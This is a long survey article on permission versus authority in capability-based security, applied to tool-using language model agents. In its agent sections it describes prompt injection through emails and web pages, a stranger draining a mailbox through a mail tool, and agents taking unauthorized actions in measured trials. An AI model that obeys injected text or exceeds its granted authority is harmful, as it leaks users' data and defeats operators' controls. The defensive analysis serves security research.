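# Permission and effective authority in tool-using language model agents

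## Permission, authority and least authority

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with which programs may use which files, services and other programs. Researchers in object-capability security, one school of access control, distinguish a program's *permission* from its *authority*. Its permission is what it may directly invoke, while its authority is every effect it can cause, including effects that pass through other programs. A program with almost no permission can therefore have a great deal of authority if a program with more permission acts on its requests.

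This vocabulary was developed decades before language models and is now applied to language model agents. A language model agent is a large language model, which by itself only produces text, connected to software that carries out operations the text calls for, such as reading a mailbox or paying a refund. Developers call these operations tools. Whoever sets up an agent can usually list its tools, but it is harder to work out what the agent could do with them, because that depends on what each tool does and on how the model responds to whatever it reads.

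### Alice, Bob and the password file

Miller and Shapiro set out the definitions in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), adapting a distinction that Bishop and Snyder drew in 1979 between *de jure* and *de facto* transfer. A *subject* is the smallest unit of computation to which a system can give its own access rights. Depending on the system, that might be all the processes running under a user's account, a single process, or one object inside a running program. An *object* is the smallest unit to which the system can grant access separately, such as a file, a page of memory or another subject. A subject has *permission* when it has a direct access right to an object and can therefore invoke the object's operations. Partial access needs no separate concept, because Miller and Shapiro treat read-only access to a file as access to a second object, a "facet" of the file that responds only to queries.

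Their example uses `/etc/passwd`, a Unix system's password file, and two programs named Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the file. Bob does not, but Alice has permission to send messages to Bob. If Alice's code sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can obtain everything in the file. Alice is then Bob's proxy, in their terms, and Bob has *authority* to read the file, even though no access rule names both Bob and the file and nobody has broken in. Bob's authority depends partly on the arrangement of permissions and partly on how Alice behaves. If a programmer rewrites Alice to stop forwarding the text, Bob loses that authority although no permission has changed.

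In his doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) retold the story with writing in place of reading. In his version, Alice writes any text Bob requests into the password file, so Bob can change a file he has no permission to access.

The definitions count only effects produced through the system's overt rules, not through covert channels such as signalling through timing. Under these definitions, as Miller and Shapiro put it, "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." For example, an operating system may record only that a database program can open one large file, while the database has its own rules about which user may read which table. A user's permissions depend on which set of rules one consults, but the effects the user can cause do not.

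Permission is the state of the access rules at a given moment, so an administrator can look it up. Determining authority also requires some knowledge of the programs. When authority cannot be determined exactly, formal theory can provide upper bounds on it.

### Two ways to copy a file

How much authority a program needs turns out to depend on something that looks unrelated to security, namely how the user tells the program which files to work on. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy one file into another:

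`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) passes `cp` two file names as strings, and `cp` must find and open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any names, the least authority with which `cp` can do its job is the authority to read and write every file that the user can read and write.

In the second command, the angle brackets make the shell open both files before `cat` starts. `cat` receives two file descriptors instead of the file names. These are small numbers that stand for files the system has already opened for that one process. One descriptor lets `cat` read `foo.txt` and the other lets it write `bar.txt`, and it needs nothing else.

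On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` and `cp` both run with all of the user's authority, but `cat` needs less of it to copy a file. If the operating system took away everything except the two descriptors, `cat` would still work and `cp` would fail.

*Excess authority is* the authority a program has beyond what its current task requires. Miller and Shapiro illustrate it with the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a score. On the common operating systems of 2003, it ran with all the user's authority, so it could have searched the user's email without breaking any of the system's rules. Under the *principle of least authority*, a component should be able to cause only the effects its present job requires. Miller adds that the authority a program needs changes as it runs, so he prefers to grant rights with each request rather than fix a list of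 them at launch.

`cp` depends on what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls *ambient authority*, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program calls `open()` with a file name, it presents no credential. The request succeeds or fails depending on which account the program runs under. The paper compares this to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone who is allowed through.

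The descriptors that `cat` receives come close to the alternative, the *object capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. A program cannot make such a reference by guessing a name or number. It can hold one from the start, get one by creating the object, or receive one from the program that creates it. It can also be introduced to an object by a third program that already holds references to both and sends it a reference to the object. Miller summarizes these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Miller and colleagues note that Unix descriptors fall slightly short of this standard because an ordinary access list governs the channel through which processes pass descriptors to each other.

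A program that holds a reference can pass on a weaker right than its own, which is called *attenuation*. The weaker right might be read-only, cover a single file, or last only until its giver withdraws it. Miller and colleagues show how the last kind works. Alice holds a reference to an object, Carol, and wants to lend it to Bob for a while. She creates a pair of small forwarding objects, gives Bob the front one, and keeps the other. Bob's messages pass through the pair to Carol until Alice tells the object she kept to drop its link. After that, Bob's reference stops working, as does any copy he has given to someone else. Because the weaker right comes from the behaviour of the forwarding objects, a list of permissions alone would not reveal it.

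### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The best-known argument for joining names to rights is a short 1988 article by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, was in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write any file in its own directory.

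The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file for writing, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

While running, the compiler had the rights of the user who invoked it as well as those granted by the licence. It was meant to write the statistics under the licence and the debugging output under the user's authority, but it had no way to tell the operating system which of the two a given request relied on. The licence therefore authorized a write of debugging output that the user's rights alone would not have allowed. *Capabilities* (2023), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, uses Miller's terms to explain that the user had authority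 to write BILL but not permission.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write output files in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX did not exist when programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write to BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. The operating system's rules about who could open a file grew until they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" and state which authority it was using. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some rights had nothing to do with files.

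With capabilities, the compiler would hold a direct reference to STAT and use it to write the statistics. The user would pass the compiler a reference to the output file, instead of the file's name, and the compiler would use that reference to write the debugging output. A user with no right to BILL would have no reference to it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

Many retellings, including the one by Miller and colleagues, simplify the story by giving the compiler access to BILL so that it can write billing records. Hardy's original is more instructive because it contains two overlapping faults. The compiler needed access to only one file, STAT, but its licence covered the whole directory. A licence limited to STAT would have protected the billing records, but it would not have prevented the confusion. A user could still have named STAT as the debugging file, and Hardy remarks in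 passing that STAT needs protection too. A narrower grant reduces the damage a confused program can do, but the program can still misuse whatever authority it has left.

A program without ambient authority can still repeat the compiler's mistake if it holds several rights and tries each in turn until one works. Miller and colleagues conclude that a deputy, their word for any program that manages authority from several parties, must track the purpose for which it received each right.

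### Least privilege, read two ways

Security engineers speak of least *privilege* more often than least authority. The phrase comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose eight design principles are still in use. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to leave fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

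The tutorial opens with a glossary that defines permission, principal, domain and some thirty other terms, but not privilege. Miller and Shapiro observed that the principle of least privilege can mean either least permission or least authority, and that there is "an enormous difference between the two".

Saltzer and Schroeder lean towards permission but do not settle the matter. They define a domain as the set of objects that a principal may currently access *directly*, and they say that they emphasise direct access. Their example of indirect access is a user who asks a database system for the average of a set of numbers that the user is not allowed to see. They defer such cases to a later part of the paper and concede that this is perhaps the main weakness of their method, because they see no reason in principle to treat the two kinds of access differently.

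An auditor who checks for least permission can pass a system that fails a check for least authority. Suppose Bob's job has nothing to do with passwords. Checking for least permission, the auditor finds no entry linking Bob to the password file and reports no fault. Checking for least authority, the auditor looks for anything Bob can reach that will act on the file for Bob, and finds Alice. Counting permissions can also overstate the harm a program can do. A program that may read a thousand public documents has a thousand permissions and can do little harm with them, while a program whose only permission is to send commands to a shell running under an administrator's account can do nearly anything to the machine.

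Least permission is the easier rule to check, because the record it needs already exists. Damage depends on authority.

### A language model with tools

A tool-using agent, such as a shop's support agent that can read customers' email and issue refunds, runs in a loop. The developer writes a description of each tool, giving its name, purpose and accepted arguments. The host program, which is the application built around the model, sends these descriptions to the model along with the user's request. The model's output may then contain a call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in values such as an order number and an amount. The call alone does not issue a refund, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation.

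The host program reads the call and executes it, using a payment key or mailbox token that the application stores. It adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces either another call or a final answer. Some tools run elsewhere. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's own machines. In either case, several parties are involved, compared with one or two in an ordinary program. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that four parties may all be distinct: the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request.

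Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026). In MCP, a host application runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers that offer tools or data (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). MCP's main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

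Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) describes an adversary who can write content, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket, but cannot alter the framework, the tools or the policy. Surapani and colleagues describe the untrusted content as borrowing the user's authority.

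The model is in Bob's position in this loop. It has no direct right to the payment service. The host program holds that right, in the form of the key, and the model gains authority over refunds because the host executes the model's calls. Inside the agent's runtime, the list of tools serves as the model's set of permissions, which an operator can read. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. The agent's effective authority also includes whatever each tool goes on to do. For example, a tool that runs shell commands is a single entry on the list, but it can give the agent all the authority of the account it runs under.

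A stranger who emails the shop has no permission over its refunds, but may have authority over them if the model reads the email and its output changes accordingly. How much authority the stranger has depends on the model's behaviour. One could determine Alice's behaviour by reading Alice's code, but it is much harder to establish in advance how a language model will respond to an arbitrary email.

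Tool calls also tend to follow the pattern of `cp`. The model emits a file path or an account number as plain text, and the host resolves it with its own credentials. Checking the format of the arguments catches malformed values, but, as Mellafe Zuvic notes, it cannot determine whether the agent may pay a well-formed account number. The July release of MCP recommends an alternative to bare names in one situation: when a server needs to carry state from one call to the next, it should issue an explicit handle, which the model then returns as an argument. The handle looks a little like a capability, but the announcement describes it only as a way to keep track of state, not as something that confers a right. The handle is also ordinary text, and Miller and colleagues warned that when capabilities are strings, anything that can copy data can pass the right along, whereas most capability systems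 keep references and data apart.

An agent can become a confused deputy, in Hardy's sense, through a user's request or through content it reads. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) considers an employee who is not allowed to see the personnel database and asks an agent that can read it for everyone's salary. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, the framework identifies a confused deputy wherever (user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*. The agent has used its own authority where it should have used the employee's. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes the case in which the authority belongs to the user but the instruction comes from the author of something the agent was asked to read. The condition on *R* would miss many such cases, because the user often does have permission for the action. For example, the shop's manager is allowed to issue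 refunds, and only the reason for this refund is wrong.

### The word "capability"

Much of this literature uses "capability" in senses that have little to do with one another. Miller and colleagues argued that it properly means an object reference, since all the major capability systems worked that way. Saltzer and Schroeder had defined it a little differently, as an unforgeable ticket that a program presents to prove its right. "POSIX capabilities", a feature of some Unix-like systems, are close to the opposite of both. They are a fixed set of flags that a program exercises ambiently, and one of them lets the program change the ownership of any file on the machine.

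Papers on agents use "capability" in further senses. In MCP, "capabilities" are the protocol features that a client or server declares it supports. Mellafe Zuvic's "capability gating" is the choice of which tools an agent sees and may name in a call. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) uses the word to mean ability, as AI researchers generally do, when it describes agents that gain capabilities far beyond what text output can produce. *DelegateGuard* and *AgentCap* (2026) stay closest to the older tradition because their capabilities are grants that a runtime issues for a task and that an agent can pass on in weaker form. Plainer names are "tool exposure" for Mellafe Zuvic's gating and "object capability" for the unforgeable reference.

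## What theory can prove about a program's authority

Researchers can rarely calculate a program's authority exactly, because it depends on how rights are transferred later and on how every program along the way behaves. They usually settle for an upper bound, a set of effects that includes everything the program can cause and perhaps some things it cannot. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the answer is a reliable "no" for any effect outside this set and a "maybe" for any effect inside it.

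### Reading a file without the right to read it

The bounds derive from *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979), which uses the Take-Grant model. The model represents a system as a graph. Each point is either a subject, such as a user, or a passive object, such as a file. Each arrow carries one or more rights, such as the right to read, to write, to *take* a right that another subject holds, or to *grant* one's own. Earlier researchers had worked out when a user in this model could obtain the right to read a file. Bishop and Snyder pointed out that a user who can never obtain that right may still obtain the file's contents.

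They called acquisition through a direct right *de jure*, and acquisition that needs no such right *de facto*. In their example, Abel has the take right over Baker, so he can copy Baker's right to read File 2 and then read the file. This acquisition is de jure. Baker and Charlie share a mailbox file that both can read and write. If Charlie copies File 3 into the mailbox at Baker's request, Baker learns its contents de facto, without having a right to File 3. Abel can then take Baker's right to read the mailbox and see the contents too, although Charlie may have believed that only Baker would.

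Four rules describe how the contents of *z* can reach *x* without a direct right:

- *x* reads something that *z* writes to (post).
- A go-between reads *z* and writes to *x* (pass).
- *x* reads a go-between that reads *z* (spy).
- *z* writes to a go-between that writes to *x* (find).

Each rule adds a "can learn from" arrow to the graph, and later steps can use that arrow. Bishop and Snyder proved that *x* can learn the contents of *z* by these rules exactly when *x* already has the right to read *z* or a suitable chain of read and write arrows joins them. Every link must carry information towards *x*, and an active subject must do the reading or writing at each link. Two passive objects in a row block the chain, because neither can move anything. A computer can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph.

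The proof covers only these four rules. Bishop and Snyder called them a representative sample and warned that real systems might allow other transfers. They also used "authority" to mean a direct right, which Miller calls permission.

### Four bounds

Miller and Shapiro extended the distinction from information to access rights, and also classified bounds by how much one knows about the programs. An *arrangement-only* bound uses the current arrangement of permissions and the rules for changing it, and assumes that any program might do anything the rules allow. A *partially behavioural* bound is tighter because it also uses knowledge of how some of the programs behave. One can calculate each kind for either permission or authority, which gives four bounds.

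In his dissertation, Miller compares these approximations with the exact quantities and asks which approximations would be safe to consult before adopting a policy that must never let Bob access Carol.

| Set | Contents | Difficulty of computing it | Safe for ruling out access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP | Current permissions | Trivial | No |
| EP | Eventual permissions | Intractable | No |
| BP | Behavioural bound on EP | "Interesting" | No |
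| TP | Arrangement-only bound on EP | Easy | No |
| EA | Eventual authority | Intractable | Yes |
| BA | Behavioural bound on EA | "Interesting" | Yes |
| TA | Arrangement-only bound on EA | Easy | Yes |

The sets are nested, with EP ⊆ BP ⊆ TP and EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA. Each permission set lies inside the matching authority set, so EP ⊆ EA, BP ⊆ BA and TP ⊆ TA. The permission sets are all unsafe because another program may pass on Bob's requests to Carol even if Bob can never gain direct access to her. TA covers such relays, but it is so large that an administrator who relied on it would reject many harmless arrangements. Miller therefore recommends BA, the smallest of the seven sets that is both safe and possible to compute.

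Even a bound based only on how permissions are arranged cannot always be computed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in the 1970s that some rules for changing permissions make it undecidable whether a program can ever gain a given right. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often assume this result applies to every system. They cite at least three protection systems for which others have proved the question decidable.

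### Following the references

The calculation is easy in object-capability systems because their rules are simple. Since "only connectivity begets connectivity", one can find the arrangement-only bound by drawing the graph of references and following the arrows. If no path joins the part containing Bob to the part containing Carol, nobody can ever introduce them. If a single object connects the two parts, whatever passes between them depends on that object. Garbage collectors use the same reasoning to reclaim memory from objects that a program can no longer reach.

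The argument fails if programs can affect each other by any route outside the graph. In ordinary Java, for example, mutable static variables let objects interact without holding references to each other. An early capability system, Cal-TSS, let a program give a right to a recipient it had no access to, so two separate parts of the graph could become connected. Data is exempt from the rules. Any program that can work out a number can have it, and Miller notes that this includes private keys.

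A path from Bob to Carol shows only that the arrangement of objects does not rule out Bob affecting Carol. Whether he actually can also depends on what the objects between them do. In *Permity*, a cap-talk mailing list thread started by Nicol (2026), Miller complained that even specialists still describe authority as reachability.

### The Caretaker

The Caretaker, the revocable forwarder described earlier, shows how much the behaviour of an intermediate object matters. Redell devised it in 1974, and Miller's version works as follows.

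1. Alice, who holds a reference to Carol, calls a function that creates a variable, `enabled`, and two objects that share it: the caretaker and the gate. The variable starts as true.
2. Alice gives Bob a reference to the caretaker and keeps the gate.
3. When Bob sends the caretaker a message, it checks `enabled`. If the value is true, it forwards the message to Carol and returns her answer. Otherwise it reports an error.
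4. To withdraw access, Alice tells the gate to set `enabled` to false.

An analysis of permissions gives the wrong result both before and after step 4. Before step 4, Bob can use Carol freely but has no permission on her. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer investigating an incident a list of everyone with access to the compromised object. Their system would list only direct permissions, so it would omit Bob. After step 4, Bob has the same permission on the caretaker as before, so by this analysis Alice has revoked nothing. Miller and Shapiro think this is why other researchers claimed that capability systems cannot support revocation.

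The bound on authority based only on the arrangement of references includes Bob's access to Carol both before and after the revocation, because the references have not changed. It also allows for the caretaker giving Bob a direct reference to Carol. Ruling that out requires reading the caretaker's code, which is a few lines long.

The code alone is not enough, because Carol might answer one of Bob's messages with a reference to herself, which would let Bob bypass the caretaker permanently. If Alice cannot trust Carol to avoid this, she can use a *membrane*, which puts a caretaker around every reference that passes in either direction and revokes them all together. A membrane lets plain data through unwrapped, because nobody can withdraw what Bob has already learned.

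Software can search for assumptions of this kind. *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (Spiessens, 2007) presents SCOLLAR, a checker that takes a description of how the trusted parts of a system behave and reports whether that behaviour guarantees a safety requirement. It also lists the ways of restricting the trusted parts that would guarantee the requirement and still let them do their work. The Caretaker is one of the patterns Spiessens works through.

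### The calculator and the data diode

In 1973, Lampson described the *confinement problem*, which is how a customer can run a program from a supplier they do not trust without the program leaking the customer's data. In Miller and Shapiro's version, Max has written a calculator that Cassie wants to use. Max sends her a factory, an object that makes calculators. It contains the calculator's code as text and holds no references to anything else. Cassie checks a stamp showing that a factory maker she trusts produced it. When she asks for a calculator, the system combines Max's code with whatever references she chooses to supply. The calculator cannot send her data to Max because it has no reference that leads to him.

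The argument would not work if Max offered Cassie a calculator that was already running, for example on his website. She could not tell what other connections it had or remove them. An agent that sends data to a remotely hosted tool is in the same position.

Cassie now makes two calculators, Q and Bond. She treats Q as having "secret" clearance and Bond as having "top secret" clearance, so Q may send information to Bond, but Bond must not send any to Q. Cassie creates a variable that can hold only an integer. She also creates two objects that share the variable: a writer, which stores an integer in it, and a reader, which returns the stored integer. She gives Q the writer and Bond the reader. This arrangement is the *data diode*. If Q writes 7, Bond can read 7. Bond cannot write to the variable, and Q cannot read it, even to get back the number it has just written.

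In 1984 Boebert argued that a capability system could not enforce a one-way rule like this. His attack begins when Q sends the writer a reference instead of a number. If Bond received the reference, he and Q could use it to build a channel in the opposite direction. The diode prevents this because the writer accepts only integers.

A list of current permissions shows that Q may use the writer and Bond may use the reader, but it has no entry joining Q to Bond. An auditor relying on it would conclude that they cannot communicate, and would miss the channel Cassie built on purpose. The arrangement-only bounds on both permission and authority are too broad. They allow for the diode passing Q's reference to Bond, and so they support Boebert's claim. The auditor has to examine the diode's behaviour to learn that it passes numbers in one direction and references in neither.

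Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels from the proof, so Bond might still signal to Q by, for example, slowing down a processor they share. Murray's doctoral thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties*, similarly states that to reason sensibly about information flow in such designs, one must assume that objects directly influence each other only through their overt interactions.

### Permission relative to a frame of reference

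Q's permissions depend on the level at which one describes the system. Under the rules of the programming language, Q has permission to send messages to the writer and authority to send integers to Bond. If one instead treats Cassie's arrangement as a small system with its own rules, in which the diode is a basic part, Q has *permission* to send integers to Bond. Q can cause the same effects under either description, which is why Miller and Shapiro call permission relative and authority invariant.

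Alan Karp, a contributor to the *Permity* thread, gave an everyday example. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a site's home page. But the server sends the contents to every visitor who requests the page, so every visitor has authority to see them. Someone who looked only at permissions might mistake the file for a safe place to keep secrets. The visitor has no permission at the level of the operating system, but does have permission to fetch the page at the level of the website.

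### The 2016 definitions

Miller's definitions were in prose. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) restated them for a small object-oriented language. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) explains the mathematics.

A state σ records all the objects that exist at one moment and what their fields refer to. From σ, the definitions distinguish three sets of possible future states:

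- EW(*P*, σ), the states that the actual program *P* can reach;
- BW(*B*, σ), the states that a behavioural description *B* allows;
- MW(σ), the states that any execution could reach under the language's rules.

An object's current permission, CP(σ, *o*), consists of the object itself and those its fields refer to. While one of its methods is running, it also includes the objects that the method's variables refer to. Its eventual permission collects its current permissions across all the states the program can reach:

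EP(*P*, σ, *o*) = ⋃ CP(σ′, *o*) ∩ dom(σ), for all σ′ in EW(*P*, σ)

Intersecting with dom(σ) keeps only objects that already exist in σ. Replacing EW with BW gives the behavioural bound, and replacing it with MW gives the widest bound, which uses no information about the program. The definitions for authority have the same structure and start from current authority, the set of objects with a field that a method call could change.

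The behavioural bound is guaranteed only if the description allows every step the program can take (*P* ⊂ *B*). In that case EP ⊆ BP, and the same holds for authority.

Koepe illustrates the definitions with four objects. Object *b* refers to *a* and has a method that adds one to a number stored in *a*. Object *d* refers only to *b* and calls that method, so it has authority over *a* without permission. Object *c* refers to *a*, but its version of the method does nothing, so Koepe concludes that *c* has permission without authority.

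That conclusion contradicts Miller, whose table places eventual permission inside eventual authority and who wrote in the 2026 thread that "permission never exceeds authority". The accounts differ because Koepe counts only the changes that *c*'s existing code would make, whereas Miller counts the right to invoke an object as a way of causing effects. Koepe also counts only changes to an object, so a program that merely reads a confidential file has no authority over it. To detect a leak, one would have to look for a change elsewhere, such as in the inbox where a copy arrives.

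### An illustration: mailbox, calendar and mail sender

A hypothetical agent, used here to illustrate the definitions, has three tools: one reads the user's mailbox, one reads the user's calendar and adds entries to it, and one sends mail from the user's account to any address.

The runtime's permission list has three entries, one for each tool. The model has no permission on the mail server or on anyone else's inbox.

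If the model may emit any call, the agent can copy anything in the mailbox or calendar to anyone with an email address. It can also send any message in the user's name, so it may have authority over what recipients do in response, such as a bookkeeper paying an invoice because the user seems to have approved it. A stranger who writes to the user has no permission on any of the tools, but the stranger's text reaches the model through the mailbox, and the model can call the mail sender, which can reach the stranger. Under the arrangement-only bound, the stranger could therefore obtain the entire mailbox.

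Suppose the developer replaces the mail sender with a reliable wrapper, a small program that accepts only the text of a message and always sends it to the user's colleague Dana. The runtime's list still has three entries. The arrangement-only bound is also unchanged, because the model is connected to the wrapper and the wrapper to the mail sender, which can reach any address. The behavioural bound is much smaller, because the wrapper's code allows mail from this tool to go only to Dana. The agent can still send her private messages or false statements in the user's name, so the wrapper reduces the agent's authority but does not limit it to what a particular task requires.

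The smaller bound depends on several facts outside the wrapper's code. The model must have no other way to call the original mail sender and no way to alter the wrapper, and Dana's account must not forward her mail elsewhere. Many calendar services also email an invitation to any guest named in a new event. If this one does, the agent can still send text to any address by adding an event. A proof based on a diagram that shows the calendar as passive storage would be correct for that diagram but would miss this route.

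### What one may assume of a language model

A behavioural bound needs a description that covers everything a component can do. The wrapper has one because it is a short program that a person can read, and nothing in an email can change its code. The safe description of the model is that it may emit any call the runtime will accept, with any values. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* treats each action as a random draw from the model, given the user's prompt, the history so far and the agent's memory. Training and instructions make some calls much rarer, but the description must still include them.

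*Can Is Not May* (Celebi, 2026) measured how far instructions alone can be relied on, in 7,427 trials covering 54 scenarios, four models and five ways of enforcing the rules. When the rules were only in the prompt and the scenario included what Celebi calls ambient social pressure, the agents carried out unauthorized actions 18.3% of the time. Even a much lower measured rate would not establish an upper bound on such actions. Celebi, who is affiliated with the company Plaw, proposes checking every tool call with a deterministic program outside the model. His guarantees for this design follow from where the check is placed, so they don't depend on how well the model follows instructions, but they do require the rules to be the right ones.

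Miller's advice for ordinary programs also applies to agents. He recommends arrangement-only reasoning for any object one does not rely on, and behavioural reasoning for the few objects one has reason to trust. In an agent, the model belongs in the first group and the wrappers in the second. *A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (2017) builds a related idea into a programming language by defining authority so that holding a wrapper does not count as holding everything behind it. Miller adds that a faulty wrapper can do only limited harm, because its own authority is limited. If a wrapper asked a second language model to approve each message, its behaviour would again be hard to bound.

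### Formal models of agents since 2026

The framework that defines a confused deputy as an agent using a permission its user lacks also lists what a system would have to know to enforce its rules: which inputs led to an action, where those inputs came from, and whether the action serves the user's task. The framework represents these as *oracles*, ideal functions that real defences can only approximate, so it defines a secure agent without showing how to build one. Its data isolation rule, which applies directly to the mailbox example, requires the relation *R* of permitted pairs to allow the flow from every source of the text in a tool call to every destination of that call.

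The visitor to Karp's web server has no permission to read the file, but the server does, and it reads the file for the visitor. If *R* contained only the operating system's access list, the confused-deputy definition would label every public website a confused deputy. The definition works only if *R* also records the indirect access that people are meant to have. This agrees with Miller, who in the 2026 thread called the confused deputy one of many bugs in which actual authority exceeds what someone intended.

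The framework's overall definition of a secure action also has a gap. It requires every action to serve the user's task, and it requires the instructions behind an action to come from an authenticated source unless the action serves the task. Any action that meets the first requirement therefore meets the second, so the source requirement excludes nothing further. In the framework's own example, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use, and the agent obeys. According to the text, this is a violation even though the purchase serves the task, but the source requirement in the formula would not exclude it.

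Some actions need several parties, such as a payment that requires both a request from an agent and approval from a manager. A path from one program to another cannot represent this requirement. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes each way of bringing about an action as a combination of conditions joined by "and", "or" and thresholds such as "any two of three". It then groups components under shared control into *trust domains*. A coalition *X* of domains has execution authority over an action *a*, written EA(*X*, *a*), if it can cause *a* without needing a decision from anyone outside *X*. The coalition is minimal if no smaller part of it could do the same.

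The method covers updates, overrides and credential recovery as well as the normal procedure. Suppose the payment system lets a manager reset a forgotten password by email, and the agent can read the manager's mailbox and use the reset page. The agent might then be able to supply both the request and the approval, which would reduce the minimal coalition from two members to one. Wu and colleagues, who work for the security company Havenlon, found a comparable reduction in a model of the company's own protocol. The ordinary procedure needs five trust domains to act together, but replacing a certificate reduces the number to three. They say they cannot guarantee that they found every hidden power, and they leave open whether anyone could bypass the controls in a deployed system.

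Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, considers permissions spread over many agents in one organization. He draws an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* can write something that *V* can read or the two can exchange messages, provided the arrow's "influence potential" is at least θ, a threshold the organization chooses. An agent's *effective autonomy* includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

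The influence potential measures how far apart the agents' resources are in the organization's hierarchy. For two different resources, Parisel starts with a distance of 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. If the resources share only the whole company, *D* is 0 and the distance is 1/2. If they share a department one level down, the distance is 1/8. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources. When agents interact through a shared resource, the potential is the largest distance between any resource *U* can write and any resource *V* can read.

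When θ is zero, every possible interaction produces an arrow, and the graph is a cautious bound for the channels it includes. Raising θ removes arrows, including some that matter. Suppose *U* can write only to a queue of support tickets, and *V* reads only that queue but can issue refunds. The largest distance between what *U* writes and what *V* reads is zero, so any θ above zero removes the arrow. A ticket from *U* might still lead *V* to pay out money, but the formula leaves out what *V* can do after reading.

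Parisel describes the result as exposure and says that an arrow is not evidence that data has moved or that one agent can command another. The same caution applies to the stranger and the mailbox. The bound is the same for a model that would forward the mailbox at the first request and one that would do so once in a million emails, because both can emit the call.

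## Experience with least authority before language-model agents

Most desktop programs, like Solitaire in Miller and Shapiro's example, run with all the authority of the person who starts them. Several groups have tried to give programs less authority, and all faced the same difficulty. A word processor, for example, has to open some of its user's files, but nobody can list those files in advance, and few users would tolerate a security question about each one.

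### CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser

CapDesk was a desktop environment for applications written in E, a programming language whose references are object capabilities. Miller credits Marc Stiegler as CapDesk's creator and main developer. CapDesk gave each newly installed application an *installation endowment*, which was access to the files it needed on every run, such as fonts and shared libraries. The application got no general access to the user's documents.

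The user granted access to a document by opening it. Double-clicking a spreadsheet's icon identified the file and gave the application the right to edit it. The File Open window worked the same way because it belonged to a *powerbox*, a separate trusted process with access to all the user's files. The application requested a file, the user picked one, and the powerbox gave the application access to that file only. Like `cat` in the earlier example, the application received access to the file itself, not just its name.

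The DarpaBrowser was a web browser built on the same foundations. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed its security in 2002, with sponsorship from DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to ERights, the E project's website, they described the browser exercise as "at or beyond the state of the art in security". They thought E made it easier to build boundaries between mutually untrusted software components, and they called it a promising direction with many open questions. Their comments support the approach but do not establish that the browser was secure.

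The review was also not entirely independent, because Tribble had already contributed code that sped up E's interpreter, and he later wrote a paper on the language with Miller.

### Polaris

CapDesk ran only applications written for it. Stiegler, Alan Karp, Ka-Ping Yee and Miller then built Polaris at Hewlett-Packard to bring the same ideas to ordinary applications on Windows XP. Polaris left Windows and the applications alone and changed only how an application started. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, it took three steps:

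1. It copied the spreadsheet to a folder that a restricted user account could access.
2. It started a synchronizer, a program that kept the copy and the original consistent.
3. It launched Excel under the restricted account, which had few permissions of its own.

If the user later chose File Open inside Excel, Polaris detected the dialogue box and substituted one from its powerbox.

Excel had no permission to change the original spreadsheet, but it had the authority to do so, because the synchronizer copied its edits back. The developers chose this arrangement partly because the authority ended when the synchronizer stopped, so a crash left no forgotten entry in an access list. Editing the original in place would also have required broader access, since programs such as Word create temporary files beside the document and need to write to the whole folder.

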